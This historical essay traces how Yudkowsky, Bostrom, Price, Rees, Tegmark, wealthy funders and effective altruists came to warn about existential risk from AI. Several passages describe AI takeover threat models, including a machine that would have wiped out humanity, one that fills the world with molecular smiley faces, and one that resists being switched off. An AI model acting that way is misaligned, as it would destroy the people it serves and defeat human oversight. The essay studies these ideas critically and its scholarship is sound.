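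The April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles* confirms that Yudkowsky's views were changing slowly. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He now called this "probably true" and added that the invention of Friendly AI had made things a bit more complicated.

### The optimisation process

Yudkowsky dated the real break to the moment he understood what he called an optimisation process. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence. He thought complicated designs could arise from evolution, which is blind, or from intelligence, which looks ahead. A reader named Emil Gilliam noticed that Yudkowsky's picture of an AI looked a lot like his picture of a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand what they were building.

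Yudkowsky changed his view while trying to write a science fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that forces a certain outcome to occur. If C has to happen, then so does B, which leads to C, and so does A, which leads to B. The effect directs events as surely as a planner would, though it has no thoughts or desires. Yudkowsky generalised from three examples (human intelligence, evolution and his plot device) to define an optimisation process as anything that restricts the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes.

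The idea helped him because it took the human associations out of the word "goal". People naturally ask whether an intelligent being might come to see that other goals are better, or that its programmers had meant something else, but not about a physical effect. In this view, an AI consists of a model that predicts the results of each action and a utility function, which is a rule for scoring those results. With a different scoring rule, the same machine would work toward different results.

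He then applied this to his own 1997 design. He decided that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind maximises a utility function, and that nobody had shown that self-modifying minds end up doing so. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise one. The objection weakens the claim that all powerful AI must work this way, but it matters less for the conclusion about the 1997 design, which requires only that a very capable machine could pursue something worthless.

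In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated the resulting judgement to late 2002. He thought it would have been vain to say that he had almost destroyed the world, but he refused to use the lack of a runnable program as an excuse, because he had fully intended to write one. He concluded that he had to say he was not ready to write code and did not yet know how to do it safely. He had previously argued that the risk of proceeding without full knowledge was worth taking. He now saw that "Nature was allowed to kill" him, and that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce it.

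### What the older documents add

Yudkowsky's messages from before he took up Friendly AI show that he already saw some danger in AI. They contradict his 2008 account, in which he wrote that during that period he had treated progress towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger".

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians' mailing list that he was still sure superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race, and said his commitment would hardly change as the probabilities of the various outcomes moved between 0% and 90%. He reasoned that humanity would die out eventually anyway, and that perhaps it would not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater.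 He went further in *The Singularitarian Principles*, suggesting that even if we knew any superintelligence would exterminate us, building one might be a goal that all humanity could share, since this would be a less pointless death than old age or a war fought with nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky had considered extinction by AI at least four years before late 2002, and had carried on because he assumed that whatever replaced humanity would be better. The idea of an optimisation process led him to drop that assumption, because a machine that fills space with unused computers is not better than humanity. This explains the change better than a sudden discovery of danger. It also fits the reasoning he reported in 2008, although he put more weight there on his failure to imagine disaster.

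Yudkowsky might answer that in 1998 he accepted extinction only in words. He wrote in 2008 that the possibility of failure had never been real to him emotionally, and compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. The defiant tone of the 1998 message fits that reading, but no document can show how real the possibility felt to him.

A smaller discrepancy concerns why he dropped the plan to publish the program. In 2008 he described this as the one change of strategy he made after realising that AI could be dangerous. In a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* after founding the institute, he instead explained that he now understood seed AI better and that a small private team might be able to build it with fewer resources than he had thought. He may have had both reasons, but he did not mention safety in that note.

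The date of the final break is hard to confirm. One commenter on the 2008 posts remembered most of it happening about a year earlier, and recalled intense relief when Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI came out. In December 2002 Yudkowsky was still explaining that the institute worked on AI and not on enhancing human intelligence because nobody was offering the money for enhancement and computers kept getting faster. By May 2004 his vocabulary had changed. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" described what he wanted to build more accurately than "artificial intelligence" did. These documents put the change between April 2001 and May 2004, which is compatible with his date.

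### Objections in 2008

Yudkowsky expected to lose status by admitting that he was not ready to write code. He wrote that people in the field gave credit for a working program, or at least for claiming to need only funding, but had no category for someone who intended to build an AI and was still trying to find out how.

The first reader to comment on the post joked, "show us the code". Another, who was serious, compared him to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life. This reader wrote that AI researchers ignored Yudkowsky because his method was vague and he never produced anything that anyone could test, not because they were too dim to follow him. Yudkowsky's reasons for not programming were sincere and, given his beliefs, sensible, but his choice left outsiders with little to check except his arguments.

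Yudkowsky had already addressed credentials in a dispute with Bill Hibbard, another writer on AI ethics. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine trained to make people smile might fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would read human faces and voices better than people do and would not be fooled by such pictures, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky retorted that nobody has to pass a professional test before talking about AI morality, which he meant as a dig at Hibbard but which also applied to himself.

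Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made the most substantial objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought anyone trying to make AI safe without a concrete design to work on would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so he thought a group that solved safety before building its AI was unlikely to finish first.

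Yudkowsky had answered the point about the race in the post. He wrote that he used to say the same thing, before he understood that his own project could be the fatal one. A group that is more careful than its rivals gains nothing if its machine kills everyone anyway. Another reader also told Legg that there is no point in arriving sooner with a plan that leads to a bad outcome. This is a good reason not to launch an unsafe machine, but it doesn't help if a less careful group launches one in the meantime. It also doesn't answer Legg's point about concrete designs, which the reader partly conceded, saying that work on the design of an AI might teach something useful about safety.

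### From building safely to not building

After 2002 Yudkowsky opposed careless attempts to build AI but still hoped to build a safe one. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a discussion between his institute and a funder, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, so his institute's mission was to "just go do it". He wanted to gather people who could map the theoretical problems, and to raise the money to pay them.

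He has since given up on that as well. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, by then head of the institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, even if it were built by a careful group with good intentions, such as the one Yudkowsky had spent years trying to assemble. They want governments to agree to stop the work.

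This reverses his advice of 2000, when he told supporters to resist or get around AI regulation. The 2008 posts explain only part of the reversal. By then he had become more sympathetic to people who worry about technology, but he still doubted that a government could do anything sensible about Friendly AI.

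## What brought in philosophers, physicists and entrepreneurs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was self-taught and held no university post. By 2015, an Oxford philosopher, a former president of the Royal Society and several very rich businessmen were giving much the same warning about AI as he was. Some of them got it from Yudkowsky, directly or indirectly. Others came to it through a wish to live much longer or a fear of nuclear war.

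According to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a magazine profile of Nick Bostrom, AI researchers stopped trying to build a whole mind after their early promises failed. They worked instead on separate abilities such as vision and speech, and questions about what would happen if the field succeeded came to seem remote, even silly. Outsiders could therefore take up those questions without much competition. This explains why so few of the early advocates were AI experts, but not why these particular outsiders cared.

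### Nick Bostrom's route

Bostrom grew up as an only child in Helsingborg, in southern Sweden, and hated school. In 1989 he came across a library anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy, with work by Nietzsche and Schopenhauer. He read it in a forest clearing and was thrilled. He decided that he had wasted his life and began to educate himself in art, literature and science. He finished his last year of school from home, taking the exams in ten weeks. He told Khatchadourian that he wanted knowledge to help him decide how to live, as well as to satisfy his curiosity.

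Besides his early training in AI and computational neuroscience, Bostrom lists a master's in philosophy and physics from Stockholm, a period studying astrophysics in London, and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000.

In 1995 Bostrom wrote a poem about a brave general who oversleeps and gallops after his army. A jet flies over, and the general realises that courage is no match for machines. Twenty years later, Bostrom described the poem as a farewell to his earlier self. If he remembered its meaning correctly, he had begun to think technology would make human excellence obsolete before he met anyone else who thought so.

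Bostrom found such people in 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list, where he became an active member. The Extropians hoped to end disease, suffering and death, perhaps by moving human minds into computers, and they wanted superintelligence as a means to these ends. He then co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic than the Extropians. Its founding is usually dated to 1998, but Khatchadourian's chronology implies 1997.

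Bostrom had little interest in conventional philosophy, because he expected superintelligent minds to do it better. He compared philosophers to people digging a subway tunnel with shovels the day before a giant bulldozer arrives, and thought it would make more sense to put up a signpost so that the bulldozer digs in the right place. In the 1990s, while Yudkowsky was still trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, Bostrom was already warning that it could be dangerous. He predicted that people would probably build it even if nobody could guarantee its safety.

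Daniel Hill, a philosopher who befriended Bostrom in London, thought Bostrom's interest in science had a more personal motive, a desire to live forever. Bostrom's conduct supports this. He has written that humanity should turn its "biggest gun on aging", and he pays a company to freeze his body after his death in the hope of being revived. But this desire explains his interest in superintelligence better than it explains his fear of it, because a person who wants life-extending technology has a reason to hurry its development unless he also thinks it may kill him first.

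Bostrom never stopped wanting people to develop advanced AI. He described his transhumanist background as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading", and in 2015 he told AI researchers at the Royal Society that it would be tragic if nobody ever developed machine intelligence to its full capacity.

Bostrom's time on the mailing list later damaged his reputation. In a 1996 message about blunt speech, he wrote that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur when describing how others would hear this. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) recounts that Bostrom learned in January 2023 that the critic Émile Torres was likely to publish the message. Bostrom published it himself, with an apology that called the message disgusting. Torres and others took the message as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that improving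 the long-run future is a key moral priority. The University of Oxford investigated and told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The message was not about AI, so it is at best indirect evidence of why he worried about AI.

### The doomsday argument

Bostrom's doctoral dissertation centred on the doomsday argument, which uses probability theory to estimate how long humanity will last. The physicist Brandon Carter came up with the argument. The philosopher John Leslie developed it and defended it at length in his 1996 book *The End of the World*.

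Suppose humanity will either die out soon, after 200 billion people have lived, or spread and last until 200 trillion have lived. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so you are about the 100-billionth. If you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, your chance of having exactly that place in the order is 1 in 200 billion if humanity dies out soon, and 1 in 200 trillion if it lasts. Your place is therefore a thousand times more likely if humanity dies out soon.

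Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, you multiply your odds by that ratio. If you started out thinking humanity had a 1% chance of dying out soon, your odds were 1 to 99. They become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

Critics mostly attack the assumption that you are a random pick from all past and future people. Nobody drew you from a list, and it isn't clear whether such a list should include our ape-like ancestors or the posthumans Bostrom hopes for. Another reply is that you are more likely to exist if more people ever live. Counting your existence as evidence in this way favours the long future by a factor of a thousand, which exactly cancels the argument.

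Bostrom defended the argument against some of its critics in papers including "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking". His supervisors respected him but rarely agreed with his conclusions.

Even if the doomsday argument works, it gives no reason to single out AI, because it raises the probability of early extinction from every cause that a person already thinks possible. A related argument of Bostrom's does point towards technology. He estimates that a civilisation whose probes travel at 1% of the speed of light could colonise our galaxy in 20 million years, which is very little time compared with the age of many planets. Yet we see no sign of other civilisations. Some step between lifeless chemistry and colonising space must therefore stop almost all of them from developing further, and Bostrom calls this step a Great Filter.

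We were lucky if the filter is behind us, but if it is ahead, civilisations like ours usually perish. Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless, because life on two neighbouring planets would suggest that the early steps are easy and make it more likely that the hard one is still to come. He doubted that asteroids or volcanoes could be the filter, since some civilisations would escape them by luck. He thought a better candidate would be a technology that almost every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys it.

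Superintelligence fits this description badly, however. A machine that killed its makers and used everything within reach for its own goal might well spread through the galaxy, and we would then expect to see it. The lack of any visible signs of alien civilizations is therefore not much of a reason to worry about AI, though it is a reason to worry about technology in general.

These arguments explain how a philosopher could come to treat extinction as a subject for calculation. Bostrom did not think extinction was near, but he argued that it would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability was worth a great deal. This argument later mattered to effective altruists.

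### James Martin's gift to Oxford

Bostrom came to Oxford in 2003 on a research fellowship. He already knew James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, written more than 100 books and produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research at Oxford on the future. Bostrom put his case to the university's fundraisers.

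People at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute used to say that he won Martin over at a university dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was when and told Ough that there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then. A small part of this went to the institute, enough to employ a few people for three years.

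The institute therefore owed its start to a futurist with wide interests rather than a donor frightened of AI. Bostrom wanted people with great general ability who were willing to work on questions that had no settled method. One of the first he hired was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, who had been working on a public exhibition explaining the brain. Sandberg started in January 2006 and lodged with Bostrom in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit.

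Sandberg's special interest was whole-brain emulation, which means copying a person's brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. In 2008 he and Bostrom published a paper on the advances this would require. Like Bostrom, he hoped for some of the technologies whose dangers he studied. He has not come to oppose technology, and he told Ough that our culture is too pessimistic and risk-averse.

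Bostrom originally planned chapters on biotechnology and nanotechnology, as well as AI, for the book that became *Superintelligence*. As he wrote, many of the other dangers came to seem less compelling to him, and AI became the book's main subject. He had thought about extinction and superintelligence since the 1990s, but he seems to have ranked AI clearly above the other dangers only around this time.

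Bostrom's next major book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), describes a world in which superintelligence has turned out well. Some readers took it as a sign that he had become more optimistic. He told Ough that his thinking had not fundamentally changed and that in 2014 it had been more urgent to explain the risks than the benefits.

### Huw Price's taxi ride

The philosopher Huw Price became involved because of a conversation with Jaan Tallinn in a Copenhagen taxi in the summer of 2011. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he knew the idea of an intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with such practical experience of software.

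Price was unusually ready to listen. He was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, and Russell had spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons. Price admires this part of Russell's work most, according to the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*. Price also knew the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had been warning about other technologies for years. He decided he could bring Rees and Tallinn together, and in 2012 the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

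Tallinn did not persuade Price to be as pessimistic as he was. Price wrote that he had not seen a strong case for that. He had an argument of his own for being concerned, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution shaped human intelligence under tight limits. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, for example, and the brain has to run on very little energy.
2. Our intelligence is what gives us control over our surroundings.
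3. Machines don't share these limits, so technology will probably do what our brains do, only much faster and better.
4. The thing that has kept us in control will then no longer be fixed, and we have no good grounds for confidence that we will come through safely.

Many people reject the third step. Price asked them how far they thought machines could get along the path from fish to humans, and what evolution did next that no machine could do. He had no idea what the answer might be. When people said that machines would never write philosophy or appreciate beauty, he replied that a machine might not need to do either to take control.

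This is a good argument that machines more capable than people are possible, but it provides little evidence about when they will arrive. Its conclusion also depends on who bears the burden of proof, since Price asks for grounds for confidence and does not claim to show that disaster is likely. That demand is reasonable when everyone's life may be at stake, but people could make it of many speculative technologies.

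In 2015, a group led by Price won £10 million for a second Cambridge centre, which takes a more positive view of AI. When he retired from his chair during the Covid pandemic, he named climate change as the next great challenge.

### Martin Rees and the bomb

Rees published *Our Final Hour*, a book about threats to civilisation, in 2003. io9 summarised its message as a 50% chance that humanity will survive until the next century. In an interview with Hulme (2017), *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, Rees put the risk of "a very severe setback to our civilization" by 2100 at 50% or more, and added that nobody can really calculate it. This is a weaker claim than io9's, because people can recover from a severe setback but not from extinction.

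Rees's concern began with nuclear weapons. He told Hulme that the Cold War was probably the first time people faced a global catastrophe of their own making, and that they could have stumbled into it by mistake. He is a patron of British Pugwash, part of an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Video on Sir Joseph Rotblat and Pugwash* (2020). Rees, the physicist Joseph Rotblat and a third person introduced a report on verifying nuclear disarmament that British Pugwash lists. CSER describes Rotblat as one of Rees's heroes.

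Rees was most concerned that new technologies, above all in biology, would let a few people cause worldwide damage by malice or by accident. AI was never his main worry. More recently he told the interview programme Keen On America that biological threats and the collapse of networks are the most dangerous technological threats in the near future. His emphasis has differed from that of other advocates since before the centre existed.

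Nuclear weapons influenced the early advocates in several ways besides bringing in Rees. Most simply, they showed that people can build something capable of ending civilisation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, told Sergay in an interview that the world changed fundamentally with the first successful nuclear test.

In Bostrom's view, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, provided the first scientific study of an existential risk. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer became concerned that a powerful enough explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A later study concluded that the weapons then in development could not do this. Physicists could settle the question because they had a good theory of the reactions involved. Nobody has had a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, so this precedent supports investigating the danger from AI but offers little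 help in measuring it.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell used a story from nuclear physics to warn his colleagues against complacency. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can soon turn out to be wrong about his own field. It can't show how often this happens, because experts must also have dismissed many inventions that never came, and those cases are rarely retold.

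Tallinn looked to the nuclear scientists as a moral example. He told Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* that the Manhattan Project's scientists could have insisted that innovation is always good, but "they were more responsible than that". This is only partly true. Johnston writes in *The great life of Joseph Rotblat* that Rotblat was the only one who quit the project for reasons of conscience. The scientists Tallinn has in mind organised after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right about superintelligence, AI researchers who wait until it has been built will be too late.

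Bostrom's institute in Oxford named rooms after Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers who each helped to prevent a nuclear war. When Khatchadourian visited in 2015, he sensed a belief there that a few technically minded people working in obscurity might save the world. Such a belief can make people persist with unpopular work, but it also flatters them, so they have reason to check their arguments more carefully.

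### Max Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and the Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked with Bostrom on the risk of global catastrophe long before he organised anything about AI. Bostrom lists a joint 2005 paper in *Nature*, "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?"

In their April 2014 article, Tegmark, Hawking, Wilczek and Russell wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but its long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it. The article appeared about three months before *Superintelligence*, although Khatchadourian describes Hawking as echoing the book's warning.

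Hawking's main contribution to the article was his fame. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risk, told Ough that Hawking and some other well-known commentators on humanity's future were dilettantes compared with Bostrom's institute, which had done years of research. That is a good reason not to treat Hawking's support as expert evidence, but it has no bearing on whether the four men's argument was sound.

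Tegmark and Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 Tegmark hosted a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety. Someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting produced the open letter that many AI experts signed that month.

Bart Selman, who helped to organise the panel that the AI profession's main society set up in 2008, recalled its mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". One change by 2015 was that the warning came from professors such as Rees and Tegmark, who were harder to dismiss than former Extropians.

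From about 2010, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, brought sudden progress in recognising speech and images. Russell said nearly all the colleagues he talked to had seen advances they did not expect. This progress probably did more than the physicists' reputations to make researchers listen, because their main reason for not worrying was that powerful AI was very far away.

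### Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk

Tallinn learned to program in Soviet Estonia, when a classmate's father gave a few bright children access to mainframe computers. He helped create the first Estonian computer game published abroad, in 1989, and took a degree in theoretical physics at the University of Tartu in 1996, according to Edge's *Jaan Tallinn*. He co-founded Skype in 2003 and sold his shares after eBay bought the company two years later, which left him with money and nothing in particular to do.

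In 2007 Tallinn found an essay by Yudkowsky called "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings, order them and format them for his phone, and then spent most of a year reading them. By the end he believed that a superintelligence might exterminate people, or dominate them as people dominate apes.

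The essay was probably not meant to frighten anyone. It places the invention of the computer fifty years in the past, which suggests that Yudkowsky wrote it in the 1990s, when he was still eager for the Singularity. Tallinn went on to read Yudkowsky's later explanations of why he had changed his mind. Tallinn therefore took about a year to follow an argument that Yudkowsky had needed much longer to work out.

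Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky to offer help. They met at a café in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. A 2018 Popular Science article dates the meeting to nine years earlier, or about 2009. Yudkowsky remembered Tallinn as one of the very few people who understood the details. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000.

The main gifts are set out below. Martin's is from Ough and the rest are from Popular Science.

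| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin | University of Oxford, with a small part for the Future of Humanity Institute | More than £70 million | 2005 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | $5,000 at first, then more than $600,000 | From about 2009 to 2018 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Almost $200,000 | 2012 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Future of Humanity Institute | More than $310,000 | By 2018 |
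| Peter Thiel's foundation | MIRI | $1.6 million | By 2018 |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | 2015 |

Tallinn funded eleven organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one of them would work. CSER studies climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons as well as AI, but Tallinn called these other subjects "gateway drugs" that might lead people to worry about AI. When a guest at a Cambridge dinner turned the conversation to the news, he said near-term risks did not interest him.

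Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership on AI, an organisation concerned with AI safety and related issues, disagreed. She told Popular Science that people might build a world nobody wants to live in if they ignore present problems, such as algorithms that pick up biases from their data. She also thought some of these problems were early versions of ones a superintelligence might cause. Tallinn answered that superintelligence brings dangers of its own. Both may be right. Work on present systems may teach something useful about later ones, but reducing bias in an algorithm doesn't by itself let anyone stop a machine that resists being switched off.

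The motives of Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, are harder to determine. His foundation gave MIRI more than Tallinn had, but the institute's aims had changed so much over the years that a donor might have supported it out of hope for AI, fear of it or both.

Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His $10 million paid for grants to researchers and was about nine times as much as Tallinn's gifts in the table combined. Academics who might once have laughed at the subject applied for the money. Ough calls it the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, and adds that critics of Bostrom's institute later used its connection with Musk against it.

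### Paying for both the warning and the technology

Some of these men also put money into building AI. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and was one of its directors, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. Musk helped set up OpenAI in 2015 and later founded another AI company, xAI. Critics reasonably ask why anyone would fund a technology he thinks might kill everyone.

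The usual defence is that others will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to have some influence over how it is built. Bostrom's prediction in the 1990s that people would build superintelligence with or without a guarantee of safety supports the first claim. A director such as Tallinn also has more say than someone who only owns shares.

But an investor's money helps a company move faster whether or not he makes it more careful, and he may profit either way. Yudkowsky once defended his own project with similar reasoning, which he later rejected. An outsider can't tell from an investment alone whether the investor wanted influence, profit or both. Tallinn, at least, cannot have taken up the concern to promote his shares in DeepMind, because he was reading Yudkowsky in 2007 and gave money to the Singularity Institute in about 2009, before DeepMind existed.

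The warnings may also have attracted people to the technology. Sam Altman had just taken charge of the start-up funder Y Combinator when he called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. He later co-founded OpenAI. Ough suggests that people like Altman might have been less aware of how powerful superintelligent machines could be if Bostrom had described them less vividly. When asked whether his institute had done good or harm, Bostrom said it was too early to tell and compared the question to asking the same about the French Revolution.

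### Shared backgrounds and different motives

Nearly all of these people had studied physics, mathematics or neuroscience, and were used to following an abstract argument to a strange conclusion. They could also risk their reputations more easily than most academics, who, Bostrom told Khatchadourian, avoided the subject because they did not want to be taken for cranks. Rees had already been president of the Royal Society, Price held a famous chair, and Tallinn and Musk were rich. Bostrom and Sandberg had less security, but Martin's gift funded their work on such questions. None of these people had built a career on AI research that the warning might have damaged.

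They also thought well of technology. Rees calls himself a technical optimist and a political pessimist, because he believes humanity needs new technology to get through the century but doubts that governments can control it. Tallinn expects advances in science to let him live for "many, many years" if AI doesn't destroy us first.

These advocates differed over what they wanted to protect. Bostrom and Sandberg wanted humanity to survive partly so that it could become something greater, with much longer lives and perhaps minds that run on computers. Rees and Price put more weight on the people and the civilisation that already exist. Price ended his 2013 essay by asking readers to think of the children in the back of the car.

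They also differed over how much AI mattered. The possibility of superintelligence was Tallinn's main reason for helping to found CSER in 2012, while Rees also worried about biological weapons and laboratory accidents. A Cambridge zoologist Price met at about that time was most afraid of bacteria that somebody might design to kill, and found the danger from AI rather far-fetched.

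## Why did campaigners for other causes turn to AI risk?

Between 2008 and 2016, some people already concerned with global poverty, climate change or other problems came to think AI risk was at least as important. Most belonged to the circles that became effective altruism. They had begun by asking how to do the most good, and their first cause was the best answer they had found so far. An argument for another cause could therefore persuade them more easily than it could persuade someone who campaigned against malaria because a relative had died of it.

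### Poverty and climate change

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they consider highly effective. It first focused on global poverty. Both men later wrote books about humanity's long-term future, Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, higher than for any other danger he considered.

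Ord was working on both subjects almost from the start. In 2010 he, Anders Sandberg and a third author published a paper about calculations that make a disaster look extremely unlikely. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) drew on their point. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the real risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the scientists are wrong.

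Katja Grace took about six years to change causes. In 2008 she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky, saying that she was looking for the best way to use her life and wanted a clearer explanation of why his plan was good. She then met a few people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI, and one of them argued strongly that she should put it ahead of the causes she had preferred, such as climate change. She decided to think about it. The next year she stayed with them for a few months and argued with them a lot, but was still not very convinced.

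In 2011 Grace began a doctorate in philosophy, hoping it would qualify her to work somewhere like Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In 2014 she joined Yudkowsky's institute and co-founded AI Impacts. By then she thought AI risk was "at least fairly plausibly" the most important thing to work on. Building a career on such a modest conclusion makes sense for someone comparing causes, who only has to think AI is a better bet than the alternatives.

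She also recalls a weekend in Britain in 2013 when effective altruists debated whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause. Extinction risk won, in that more of the audience moved towards it than away from it. People who spend a weekend comparing causes are unusually willing to change their minds in a debate, so the result is weak evidence of how aid workers would have responded to the same speeches.

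### The astronomical waste argument

The argument that moved many of these people does not mention AI. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by asking what humanity loses by waiting to settle space. Our galaxy's supercluster, a huge group of galaxies, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Humanity would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

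Bostrom concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, should care far more about safety than speed. The numbers do seem to be a reason to speed up technology as much as possible, and the young Yudkowsky had wanted to hurry for a similar reason. But galaxies last for billions of years, and anything we do now could delay settling them only by years or decades, whereas humanity would lose everything if it died out. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion.

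The encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from never settling space, whereas Bostrom's title referred to the loss from settling it late.

In 2013 Bostrom gave a version that leaves out space travel altogether:

1. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.
2. At least a billion people could live on it sustainably at any one time.
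3. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about 100 years each.
4. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.
5. Reducing the risk of extinction by that amount saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average, or 100 million.

Someone who has spent years comparing charities by how many lives they save will quickly see why this argument is strong, because no malaria charity can save 100 million people. They can accept it without adopting new values, as long as they count future lives as much as present ones.

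A reader could accept Bostrom's argument about extinction and decide to work on pandemics rather than AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled that the people who introduced him to the argument then made a separate case that AI was an especially important danger and that few others were working on it.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Bostrom also did the calculation with a much larger future population, 10⁵² lives, and gave that figure only a 1% chance of being right. He concluded that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth 10²⁰ lives. On his own numbers the answer should be 10³⁰, ten billion times larger, but the mistake doesn't change his conclusion. If an error of that size makes no difference, the calculation will favor reducing extinction risk with almost any inputs, which is a good reason not to rely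 on it alone.

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people have inflated estimates of this kind. One way to do so is to assume that humanity will last a billion years if it survives the present danger. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, humanity would last only about ten centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that is about 10¹⁰ lives instead of 10¹⁶.

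The argument also depends on whose lives count. Many philosophers hold that we have duties to people who exist or will exist, but no duty to bring more people into existence. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that his conclusion is weaker on that view. The loss from extinction would then be about 40 years of life for each of the roughly six billion people alive at the time, which he thought comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. The table shows what the same tiny reduction in risk achieves under each assumption.

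| Assumption | Lives at stake | Lives saved by cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| A billion people at a time, with a 10% risk of extinction every century | About 10¹⁰ | About 100 |
| Only the people alive in 2003 count | 6 × 10⁹ | 60 |

Advocates can answer the point about later centuries by arguing, as Ord does in *The Precipice*, that the present is unusually dangerous. If humanity survives this period and the risk then falls close to zero, the long future counts in the calculation again. This may be true, but it is a prediction about the next billion years, and most of the value in the first row depends on it.

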